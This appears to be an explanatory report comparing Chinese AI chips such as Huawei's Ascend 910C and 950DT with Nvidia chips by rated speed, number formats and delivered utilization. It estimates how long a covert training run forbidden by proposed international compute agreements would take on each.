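# The performance gap between Chinese and Nvidia AI chips and the length of a covert training run

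## Training compute, AI chips and covert training runs

Companies train large AI models on thousands of specialised processors, known as AI chips, that work together for weeks or months. The American company Nvidia is the largest designer of these chips. Chinese companies, led by Huawei, design slower ones, which have mattered more since 2022, when the United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. An international agreement might forbid training runs above a certain size, and a state that had signed it could secretly start a forbidden run on a cluster of Chinese chips in an undeclared building. The run would take longer than it would on the same number of Nvidia chips, which would give inspectors more time to find the building.

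A covert training run exceeds the agreed limit and uses chips hidden from the other parties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes such runs from cheating inside a known data center. Inspectors at a known data center can attach devices to the chips or check their logs, but with a hidden cluster they must first establish that it exists. The paper's threshold for large-scale use of AI computing power is thousands of chips running for several months. With slower chips, the same amount of computation takes more chips or more time.

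### The time formula

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its performance on a large body of examples. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For many language models, a good estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. In its AI Act guidelines, the European Commission (2025) uses this formula to estimate 7.5 × 10²² FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens.

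The Commission's other method starts from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips, their rated speed, the share of that speed in actual use and the length of the run. Turned around, the same equation gives the length of the run:

**days = training compute ÷ (number of chips × rated speed × utilization × 86,400)**

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose a run of that size uses 1,000 Nvidia H100s, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A chip's rated speed is the most operations per second it can do in theory, which for the H100 is 989 trillion with 16-bit numbers. Utilization is the share of rated speed that goes into useful model arithmetic, assumed here to be 40%. Over the 86,400 seconds in a day, the cluster does about 3.4 × 10²²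 operations, so the run takes 29 days.

Huawei's Ascend 910B is roughly a third as fast as an H100, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by the research group Epoch AI. At the same utilization, replacing each H100 with a chip a third as fast would lengthen the run from 29 days to 88. The state could still finish in 29 days if it obtained 3,000 of the slower chips. Either way, the run uses about 88,000 chip-days (chips multiplied by days), compared with 29,000 for the H100s. The tradeoff between chips and days is only approximate, because utilization can fall as a cluster grows.

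Utilization can matter as much as rated speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts it between 20% and 60% for language models. A chip loses time when data cannot reach its circuits fast enough, and when one calculation has to wait for the result of another. Across that range, the H100 run takes from 20 to 59 days. This threefold difference is as large as the one between the fast and slow chips in the example, so a comparison based only on rated speed could miss half of the gap or show a gap that doesn't exist.

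The formula roughly matches practice. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, using about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40% utilization, the formula gives 71 days, which is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as the usual length of a leading run. They also report the view that runs are unlikely ever to last more than a year. The usual argument is that a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish first. A state with a fixed stock of hidden chips has less to gain from waiting, so the one-year limit may not hold for a covert run.

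The Commission accepts compute estimates that are off by as much as 30%, since even developers struggle to know the total before a run ends. Its count includes compute used to generate private synthetic data but leaves out failed experiments. A covert project would need chip time for those too, so the formula, which gives the length of the final run, gives only a minimum for the length of the project.

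### Dies, memory, links and number formats

An AI chip is a package containing one or more dies, small rectangles of silicon that hold the arithmetic circuits. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the dies supply them with data. HBM is the most expensive component, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the dies for nearly all AI chips and joins them to the memory. Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

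A large model does not fit on one chip, so the chips in a cluster also need fast links to exchange partial results. If the links or the memory are slow, the arithmetic circuits sit idle and utilization drops. Epoch AI therefore calls arithmetic speed "only half the story" in comparisons of Chinese and Western hardware.

Rated speed also depends on the number format, which sets how many bits the chip uses to store each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 and BF16 use 16, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Using fewer bits makes each number less precise, but each halving roughly doubles the operations per second. Erben and colleagues note, though, that a model trained in FP32 is only marginally better than one trained with the same number of operations in FP16. In 2025 they described FP16 as the industry standard, at least in public, and FP8 as promising. By late 2026 Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database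 of chip shipments, treated 8-bit formats as widely used for training at the major laboratories.

Switching to FP8 doesn't help a state stay under the legal limits on training compute, because 8-bit operations count in full. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, and Scher and colleagues count either the actual operations or their FP16 equivalent, whichever is higher. But FP8 can shorten the run. If utilization held steady, the 1,000 H100s would need about 15 days for 10²⁴ FLOP in FP8, compared with 29 in FP16. A state whose chips have no fast FP8 mode can't save time this way.

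### H100-equivalents and total processing performance

Clusters contain different chips, so analysts convert them to a common unit. The H100-equivalent, or H100e, expresses computing power as the number of H100s with the same rated speed. For example, three chips that are each a third as fast as an H100 make one H100e. Scher and colleagues define one H100e as 989 trillion FP16 operations per second, while Epoch AI divides a chip's 8-bit speed by the H100's. The two methods give the same result for most chips, because halving the precision from 16 to 8 bits usually doubles the speed.

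US trade rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is rated speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. A January 2026 White House proclamation on semiconductor tariffs counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations and, if a chip supports several formats, uses the highest product. It also requires the speed for ordinary ("dense") arithmetic, not the higher speed that some chips reach by skipping zeros. A chip that does 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that does 300 trillion at 16 bits. The H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824.

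Both measures can overstate how useful a chip is for training. Epoch AI's measure counts either FP8 or INT8, an 8-bit format for whole numbers, and TPP also counts integer operations. But INT8 is used mainly to run trained models. A chip with fast INT8 and no FP8 gets full credit under both measures, though its owner would probably have to train in 16 bits. One H100e of such chips would train as fast as an H100 running in 16 bits, but would take twice as long as an H100 running in FP8.

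Total processing performance (TPP) also leaves out memory and the links between chips, so regulators consider them separately. For sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) offers case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200, only if their memory bandwidth is also below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Applicants must also report the speed of the links between chips, the amount of memory in the package and the peak power draw.

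Scher and colleagues think that memory and the other factors H100e omits matter less than operations per second. Epoch AI calls H100e an "imperfect proxy" and has since built an index for inference (running finished models) that includes memory and links. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity for inference by AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while plain computing power grew 2.6-fold. Training puts other demands on a chip, so the size of that gap does not carry over to it. For a covert run, H100e is best read as a first estimate, which then has to be corrected for utilization.

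### Compute limits in proposed agreements

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of AI far beyond human ability until it can be done safely. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, contains the most concrete limits. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and runs above 10²³ FLOP that further train existing models. Runs above 10²² FLOP but below these limits need approval and monitoring. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that passes 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission and assess the model's risks, but the Act doesn't ban training above that threshold. The times below come from applying the formula to the cluster in the earlier example.

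| Threshold | Training compute | Time on 1,000 H100s (16-bit, 40% utilization) |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, monitoring begins | 10²² FLOP | 7 hours |
| MIRI draft, ban on further training of existing models | 10²³ FLOP | 3 days |
| MIRI draft, ban on new training runs | 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days |
| EU AI Act, duties for developers | 10²⁵ FLOP | 293 days |

The ban would set a limit below the compute used to train some existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. They cite an estimate that it falls by a factor of three each year. They describe their numbers as best guesses that would need further study.

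The draft also limits hardware. Any cluster with more than 16 H100e of computing power, or more memory than 16 H100s have, must be in a declared, monitored facility. The draft lists Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend chips, as an example of a cluster above this limit. A cluster at the limit, with 16 H100s running in FP8 at 50% utilization, would reach the monitoring threshold in 7.3 days but need two years to reach the ban.

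For slower chips, the memory clause is stricter than the limit on computing power. By computing power alone, a state could keep 48 chips with one-third of the H100's speed outside monitoring. But if each had the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, the state would hit the memory limit at 16 chips, which would need about six years to reach the banned level of training compute at the same utilization and with the same gain from FP8. Staying under the cluster limit is therefore not a practical way to complete a forbidden run, especially with Chinese chips. The state in the opening example also has to break the hardware rule and hide hundreds or thousands of chips.

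No such agreement is in force as of early December 2026. Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for one did not yet exist. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to a dialogue on AI, due to meet by November according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes statements from both governments that add a channel for AI incidents. In late November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). None of these steps, as reported, limits training compute.

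### The Chinese suppliers

A domestic chip is an AI chip that a Chinese company designed, even if some of its parts were made outside China. Huawei, the telecommunications company, is the main supplier. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Ascend chips made up roughly 6% of the AI chips that the world's five largest designers shipped in 2025. Programmers use Ascend chips through CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software. Cambricon, which grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, specialises in AI chips. Hygon also sells AI accelerators, but it is better known for server processors that it developed under a licence from the American company AMD. Moore Threads and Biren are younger companies that design graphics processors, as Nvidia does. A former head of Nvidia's China business founded Moore Threads in 2020. The internet companies Baidu and Alibaba run chips from their own chip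 businesses, Kunlun and T-Head, in their data centers.

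## Arithmetic speed of Chinese and Nvidia chips in each number format

Nvidia's B300 is about four times as fast as Huawei's newest training chip, the Ascend 950DT, with 16-bit numbers and almost seven times as fast with 4-bit numbers. Huawei's older chips have no circuits for 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point numbers, so they fall further behind whenever an Nvidia chip switches to a narrower format. How much longer a covert run would take therefore depends on which formats can train a large model.

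### Rated speeds

Speeds below are in TFLOPS (trillions of operations per second) and are dense, meaning the chip doesn't skip zeros. Nvidia often lists the higher speed with zeros skipped, such as 3,958 TFLOPS for the H100 in FP8, which is twice its dense speed. Nvidia also gives totals for servers with eight B200s or B300s, which have to be divided by eight to get the speed of one chip. Most of the Ascend 950 figures come from Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who keeps reference pages on supercomputing hardware. He took them from Huawei's Chinese-language white paper.

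| Chip | BF16 (TFLOPS) | FP8 (TFLOPS) | FP4 (TFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | none | none | 80 | 2.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 180 | 8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | about 260 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 | 19.2 or 22 (disputed) |
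| Huawei Ascend 910B, fastest version | 400 | none | none | 64 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 781 (disputed) | none | none | 128 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR, 32 cores | 486 | 919 | 1,784 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT, 36 cores | 547 | 1,034 | 2,007 | 144 | 4 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT, as listed for the Atlas 950 | 486 | 919 | 1,783 | 96 | 4 |
| Moore Threads MTT S4000 | 100 | none | none | 48 | 0.77 |
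| Cambricon MLU370-X8 | 96 | none | none | 48 | 0.61 |

The 950DT has two rows because Huawei sorts these chips by the number of working cores. The fastest version has 36, but the systems in Huawei's catalogue use slower ones. *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* lists 58,800 TFLOPS in FP8 for a cabinet of 64 chips, or 919 per chip, which is 11% below the fastest version. The eight-chip server in *Atlas 650E Server Specifications* averages 804 per chip, 22% below the fastest version. The chips in both products have 96 GB of memory instead of 144. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote at Huawei's annual conference, Eric Xu (2025) had promised 1,000 TFLOPS in FP8 for the whole 950 series. Only the 36-core version reaches that, so estimates based on it overstate the speed of the chips in these systems.

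Rubin is Nvidia's newest generation. Nvidia lists a rack of 72 Rubin chips as available now, but still marks the specifications on its page for eight-chip servers as preliminary. The rack and server pages give different figures for memory bandwidth but the same figures for arithmetic speed. The B300 comes in more than one version. Lockwood lists 15,000 TFLOPS in FP4 for the faster one, which Nvidia sells in its GB300 systems.

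Other Chinese makers publish less about their chips. The Moore Threads and Cambricon cards in the table have full public specifications, but each has only about a tenth of the H100's 16-bit speed. Both companies have newer, faster training chips, but the public specifications for those are less complete. Biren rated its BR100 at 1,024 TFLOPS in BF16 in 2022, and Epoch AI notes that it was "allegedly the fastest chip on the market" at its release. Biren depended on TSMC to make the BR100, and TSMC stopped producing advanced chips for the company in October 2022, after new US export controls, so a state could not count on obtaining thousands of them.

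### Two dies in the 910C

The disputed speed of the 910C matters because the chip was Huawei's best in 2025 and could make up much of a hidden stockpile. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that Huawei's documentation first listed 50 cores for the top version and later 24, the same number as a 910B. It concluded that Huawei had probably planned to double the 910B's performance and then cut the chip back, perhaps because of manufacturing problems. If CSET is right, a 910C would do about 376 TFLOPS, and a covert project would need twice as many of them as the table implies.

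*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper by Huawei's own engineers on the 384-chip system, describes a larger chip, with two identical dies in one package. Each die has 24 cores for matrix arithmetic, and the two share eight stacks of memory. The two accounts are consistent if Huawei's documentation at some point began to count dies instead of packages. Another Huawei page, *Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD*, does count dies. It describes a module made of two linked "processors", with eight modules in each compute node. The engineers' paper puts eight chips in a node of the same system, so one module must be one 910C, with 48 cores.

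The speed of the full system supports this. Xu put it at up to 300,000 TFLOPS for 384 chips, or 781 per chip, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* identifies the total as dense BF16. With 24 cores per chip, the system would reach about half of that. CSET's formula multiplies 8,704 operations per core per clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. At 1.8 billion cycles per second, the clock speed of the faster 910Bs, it gives 752 TFLOPS for a chip with 48 cores and 783 for one with 50. That leaves an uncertainty of about 4%, which is too little to affect an estimate of a training run.

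### Why the newer chip scores lower

The 950DT came after the 910C but is 30% slower in BF16. Its total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in US export rules, is also 30% lower, at about 8,750 against 12,500. Its new formats don't raise its TPP, which is 8,272 in FP8 (1,034 × 8) and 8,028 in FP4 (2,007 × 4). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei still can't match Nvidia on AI chips, says CFR report* points to the same drop in Huawei's roadmap.

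The main reason is that the 950 contains less silicon. According to Epoch AI, Huawei replaced two dies of about 665 square millimetres each with two of about 400, probably because smaller dies are less likely to have defects. The number of cores fell from 48 to 36, while the BF16 speed of each core hardly changed (16 TFLOPS in the 910C and 15 in the 950DT). Huawei also used some of the remaining area for circuits that make the chip easier to program but add little to its peak speed.

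In return, the chip gained support for FP8 and FP4. A 950DT does 1,034 TFLOPS in FP8, a third more than a 910C does in BF16, with 40% less silicon. If 8-bit training works, the 950DT is therefore the faster training chip despite its lower TPP.

Epoch AI's H100-equivalents (H100e) can mislead in the same way. Epoch rates the 910C higher than the 950DT, at 0.79 H100e versus 0.52, because it compares the 910C with an H100 working in 16 bits and the 950DT with an H100 working in 8 bits. Compared with an H100 running in FP8, the 910C would rate only 0.39.

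### The gap in each format

The next table shows how many times faster each Nvidia chip is than the Chinese chips, using the 36-core version of the 950DT. The last column compares Nvidia chips training in FP8 with the 910C, which has to train in BF16.

| Nvidia chip | 950DT, both in BF16 | 950DT, both in FP8 | 950DT, both in FP4 | 910C, both in BF16 | 910C in BF16, Nvidia in FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
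| H100 or H200 | 1.8 | 1.9 | n/a | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| B200 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| B300 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| Rubin | 7.3 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 5.1 | 22.4 |

The choice of format has little effect on the gap between Chinese chips and the H100 or B200, as long as both sides are measured in the same one. It matters for the B300 because that chip is 50% faster than the B200 in FP4 but no faster in FP8 or BF16. (Epoch AI's figure of 6.75 for the FP4 gap uses Huawei's rounded speed of 2,000 TFLOPS.) Nvidia also cut the B300's 8-bit integer speed from 4,500 trillion operations per second to about 150. Rubin continues the shift towards narrow floating-point formats. It is 1.8 times as fast as the B300 in BF16 and 3.9 times as fast in FP8, so a 16-bit comparison misses most of what Nvidia gained in its latest generation.

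Part of the small difference between the BF16 and FP8 columns comes from how Huawei calculates its chips' speed. An AI chip's cores contain matrix units, which multiply large grids of numbers and do most of the arithmetic in training, and vector units, which handle simpler steps. Nvidia's figures in these formats cover only its matrix units, which it calls Tensor Cores. CSET found that Huawei's figures have also included the vector units since the 910B, and Lockwood notes the same for the 950.

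The published speeds make it possible to separate the two. Lockwood reports that the 950's matrix units run twice as fast in FP8 as in 16 bits, and four times as fast in FP4. If the vector units add the same amount in every format, the 950DT's three speeds fit a matrix speed of 487 TFLOPS in BF16 plus 60 from the vector units:

- BF16: 487 + 60 = 547
- FP8: 2 × 487 + 60 = 1,034
- FP4: 4 × 487 + 60 = 2,008, against a published 2,007

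With the vector units left out, the H100 is 2.0 times as fast as the 950DT and the B300 is 4.6 times as fast, in both BF16 and FP8. This correction slightly lowers Huawei's speed relative to Nvidia's in every case.

The 910B also comes in several versions, which CSET puts at 280 to 400 TFLOPS. The H100 is 2.5 times as fast as the fastest version and 3.2 times as fast as the 313-TFLOPS version. Epoch AI's rule that a 910B is a third as fast as an H100 therefore fits one of the slower versions.

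Memory is less of a problem for the 950DT than arithmetic. An H100 can do about 590 FP8 operations for every byte its memory can deliver, and a 950DT about 260, so the Huawei chip should spend less time waiting for data. The 950PR uses the same die with cheaper, slower memory, and Huawei intends it for recommendation systems and for processing users' prompts to finished models. But its ratio of about 570 operations per byte is close to the H100's, and its specifications don't rule out training. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make more than twice as many 950PRs as 950DTs in 2026.

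### Training in 8 bits

A number format that works for running a finished model can fail in training, because training changes the parameters in many tiny steps and a coarse format can round those steps away. The FP8 layout most often used for training has one bit for the sign, four for the scale and three for the digits. Its neighbouring values are about 6% to 12% apart, compared with less than 1% in BF16.

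Nvidia added FP8 to its chips with the H100 in 2022. The best-known demonstration that FP8 works for large-scale training is DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training the model, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek ran most of the matrix multiplications in FP8 but kept sensitive parts, such as the attention mechanism and the output layer, in 16 or 32 bits. It also kept a 32-bit master copy of the parameters so that small updates could accumulate. Each small block of numbers had its own scaling factor, so an extreme value reduced precision only within its block.

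DeepSeek checked the method by training two smaller models in both BF16 and FP8. One had about 16 billion parameters and was trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the other had about 230 billion and was trained on 0.9 trillion. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, differed by less than 0.25% between the formats, a small difference given that FP8 nearly doubles the arithmetic speed.

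Using FP8 shortens a 16-bit run by somewhat less than half, because parts of the work stay in wider formats. For example, if 90% of the run's time goes to operations that FP8 can do twice as fast, the run would take 55% as long with FP8.

The 910B and 910C can't use this method at full speed. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists INT8 as the 910C's only 8-bit format. The CloudMatrix paper claims that INT8 makes the chip about as efficient as one with FP8 circuits, but the paper is about serving finished models. Zhao, Zhen and colleagues found in *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs* that INT8 suits data within a narrow range, while floating-point formats do better when values vary widely. Training values vary very widely, especially the gradients, which determine how far each parameter moves. Unless someone demonstrates large-scale INT8 training on these chips,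 it is safer to assume that they train in 16 bits.

The 950 supports standard FP8, so in principle DeepSeek's method carries over. It also supports HiF8, Huawei's own 8-bit format, which has nearly the range of FP16 but much less precision, although Xu described it as nearly as precise. *Ascend HiFloat8 Format for Deep Learning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that HiF8 covers 38 powers of two, close to FP16's 40, but has at most three bits for the digits, where FP16 has ten. HiF8's precision is highest for values near one and falls towards the extremes. The wide range could simplify training because the numbers need less rescaling. HiF8 runs at the same speed as FP8 on the 950, so the choice between them doesn't change the ratios.

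### Training in 4 bits

A 4-bit floating-point number can take only 15 different values, from −6 to 6. To make the format usable, chips store small groups of numbers with a shared scaling factor. MXFP4, an industry standard that the 950 supports, uses groups of 32 and restricts the factor to powers of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses groups of 16 and a more precise factor, so rounding errors are smaller.

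In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, and compared it with the same model trained in FP8. The NVFP4 model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher near the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. Nvidia had to leave about 16% of the model's linear layers, where most of the multiplication happens, in BF16 to keep training stable, which reduces the gain in speed.

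In the same study, Nvidia trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens in NVFP4, and the MXFP4 version needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss. If that penalty held for larger models, the 950DT's 2,007 TFLOPS in MXFP4 would be equivalent to about 1,480 in NVFP4. The B300's lead in 4-bit training would then be about 9 times instead of 6.7, and the 950DT would gain at most about 40% by moving from FP8 to FP4. Nvidia has an interest in making its own format look good, and better training methods might reduce the penalty.

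By 2026 Nvidia had used NVFP4 to train a full-size model, Nemotron 3 Super, on 25 trillion tokens. The model has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token, so by the usual formula its training took about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban a new training run of this size. A developer with the right Nvidia chips can therefore already do such a run mostly in 4 bits.

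Huawei has its own 4-bit format, HiF4, which uses several levels of scaling factors. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) reports training losses within 1% of those in full precision, both for conventional models and for models that activate only some of their parameters for each token. Zhao and colleagues found that HiF4 also avoids the collapse in accuracy that 4-bit whole numbers cause in finished models. But Lockwood doesn't list HiF4 among the formats that the 950's matrix units support, and Xu presented it as a feature of the next-generation Ascend 960. A state with 950s would have to use MXFP4 for fast 4-bit training.

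### The ratio for a training run

For a run on 950DTs, the FP8 ratio is the best default. Both sides can use FP8, and DeepSeek has shown that it works for a model larger than the proposed ban would allow. In FP8, a 36-core 950DT is about half as fast as an H100. A B300 is 4.4 times as fast as the 36-core 950DT and 4.9 times as fast as the chips that Huawei lists for the Atlas 950.

For a stock of 910Cs, the mixed ratio in the last column of the table is more realistic than the ratio between equal formats, because an owner of B200s or B300s would have little reason to train in 16 bits. In FP8, these chips are almost six times as fast as a 910C in 16 bits. The popular comparison, in which a 910C is about a third as fast as a Blackwell chip, assumes that both train in 16 bits.

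The FP4 ratio of 6.7 is less useful because it assumes that 4-bit training works equally well on both companies' chips. The evidence so far is stronger for Nvidia's format than for the 950's. If Nvidia's customers move to 4 bits while Huawei's stay at 8, the B300's advantage over the 950DT will be 13 times, and Rubin's will be 34 times.

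## How much of the rated speed Chinese chips deliver in training

In published training runs, Huawei's Ascend chips deliver between about 15% and 50% of their rated speed, depending mostly on the type of model. With dense models, which use all of their parameters for every token, the Ascend clusters in these runs reach about the same share of rated speed as Nvidia clusters. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, reduce that share on any chip, but more on Ascend chips than on Nvidia's. A covert project would probably choose a mixture-of-experts model because it needs less arithmetic to reach a given level of ability, so the low end of the range matters more.

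### Where a training run loses speed

Developers usually report utilization as model FLOPs utilization (MFU). They multiply the tokens processed per second by the operations each token needs, then divide by the cluster's rated speed. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that a chip can look fully occupied while its MFU is low, because moving data also keeps it busy.

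*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, gives detailed measurements from an Ascend system. The institute further trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Ascend 910Cs and profiled one training step. The step launched 206,503 kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. The main matrix multiplications kept the matrix cores busy 85% to 95% of the time. Sparse attention, which picks out the earlier tokens that matter for the current one, used the hardware much less efficiently. One of its kernels took 17% of all computing time, more than any other kernel, but used the chip's arithmetic units for less than a tenth of that time. It spent the rest fetching scattered pieces of data and working out where to find the next ones.

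Memory access slows simple operations. In the same step, the chip converted numbers from one format to another 40,063 times, which took 6% of computing time. During these conversions, the loading circuits were busy 90% of the time and the arithmetic circuits only 6%. Engineers reduce the delay by fusing several operations into one kernel, so that intermediate results stay on the chip.

The amount of memory matters too. Each of the two dies in a 910C has 64 GB, and the training run reserved up to 55 GB of it. If the data don't fit, the developer has to spread the model over more chips, move some data to the host computer's slower memory, or discard intermediate results and recalculate them. Recalculation lowers MFU, which doesn't count the repeated arithmetic as useful.

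Communication was the largest loss, taking 52% of the time that kernels spent running on the chips before tuning. Almost half of this communication time went to combining partial results from chips that shared a layer or held copies of the model. Another 37% went to passing results from one group of layers to the next, including time spent waiting for them, and 14.5% went to sending tokens to their experts. Chip placement affects these delays. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), assigning work to servers at random can make training on a cluster of 512 chips two to three times slower.

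Chips also sit idle when they form a pipeline, in which each holds a different group of layers. The later chips have to wait for the first results. With *p* stages and *n* small batches of data per step, the idle share is

**idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + n)**

*Pangu Ultra* (2025), a report by Huawei's model team, describes a cluster that held 128 copies of the model, each split into eight stages. For most of the run, a step contained 2,048 text sequences, or 16 per copy. Without interleaving, the idle share would have been 7 ÷ 23, or about 30%. Huawei split each chip's layers into six pieces and interleaved them, which in effect multiplies *n* by six and cut the idle share to 7 ÷ 103, or 6.8%. A larger cluster holds more copies, so if the step size stays the same, each copy gets fewer batches and the idle share rises.

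Failures also slow training, because all the chips in a run work in step. One faulty chip can stop thousands, and the developer then has to restart from the last saved copy of the model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU on Nvidia B300s of 21% in steady operation and 18% when the slow period after each restart is included. That difference lengthens a run by a sixth, and neither figure includes time when the cluster was stopped.

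### What CANN has to supply

Developers describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch or Huawei's MindSpore. The framework breaks the model into operations and, with its add-on libraries, divides them among the chips. Huawei's CANN software then has to supply a fast kernel for each operation and send the kernels to the chip without gaps. Its HCCL library exchanges results between chips. If CANN has no kernel for a new kind of layer, the framework builds the layer from many small general-purpose kernels, each of which reads from and writes to memory separately. This caused much of the fragmentation in the DeepSeek-V4-Pro run.

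Developers using Huawei's Ascend chips often have to write software that CUDA users can download. Huawei introduced CANN, its counterpart to CUDA, in 2019, twelve years after Nvidia introduced CUDA. Epoch AI reports that developers often describe CANN as unstable and poorly documented, with frequent crashes. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and the speech-technology company iFlytek to help move their training code from CUDA. The work at iFlytek involved several hundred Huawei staff and, at its peak, more than a thousand engineers, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026). A state could order Huawei to help a covert project in the same way, but each added engineer could reveal it.

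Writing a kernel for Ascend also takes more work. The programmer has to write both the code that runs on the chip and the code on the host computer that schedules it, and control by hand how data move through the chip's small internal memories. AI coding models have been trained on a lot of public CUDA code but little Ascend code. The Shenzhen institute therefore built an AI agent, AuraKernel, that rewrites slow Ascend kernels and tests each version on the hardware. If such agents become reliable, CUDA's head start will matter less.

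Huawei trained both of the Pangu models described below with MindSpeed, its library for adapting training code to Ascend, together with Megatron, a framework that Nvidia developed and published. A covert project could use the same public code.

Software changes alone have produced gains as large as those from a new generation of chips. The Shenzhen institute started from an open-source recipe with an MFU of 11.67% and reached 34.22% on the same hardware. Without that work, the same training would have taken 2.9 times as long.

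### Huawei's Pangu models

Huawei trained Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips. By the usual formula, that took 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about ten times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. MFU was about 43% after Huawei balanced the pipeline, and rose to just over 52% after it fused kernels and overlapped communication with calculation. Huawei doesn't name the chip, but 64 GB of memory per chip and eight chips per server fit the Ascend 910B. At 52% MFU, the run would have taken 73 days on the fastest version of the 910B and 104 days on the slowest.

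This is the best evidence that Ascend chips can train large models efficiently. It comes from one company that designed the chip, the software and the model to work together, so another developer would probably get somewhat lower efficiency.

The sparse model achieved a smaller share of the chips' rated speed. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active for each token. Huawei first simulated about 10,000 model designs to find one that suited its chips, then trained that model on about 6,000 of the chips. Huawei's changes raised MFU from a baseline of 18.9% to 30.0%. The table gives the cumulative gain after each group of changes.

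| Change | Cumulative gain in MFU over the baseline |
|---|---|
| Recalculating or moving out only selected data | 15.8% |
| Overlapping communication with calculation | 28.6% |
| Removing delays on the host computers | 49.2% |
| Fusing kernels | 58.7% |

The run's reported speed implies utilization below 30%. The cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second. At six operations per active parameter per token, that is 57 TFLOPS per chip, or 14% to 20% of the 910B's rated speed, depending on the version. Huawei probably counted operations that this estimate leaves out, such as comparing tokens in attention, and may also have divided by a lower rated speed. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a study of training on Huawei's Atlas 900 A3, uses a rated speed of about 353 TFLOPS per 910C die, which matches the speed of the matrix units alone (24 cores × 8,192 operations × 1.8 billion cycles per second).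 Huawei's rating for the whole system works out to about 390 TFLOPS per die.

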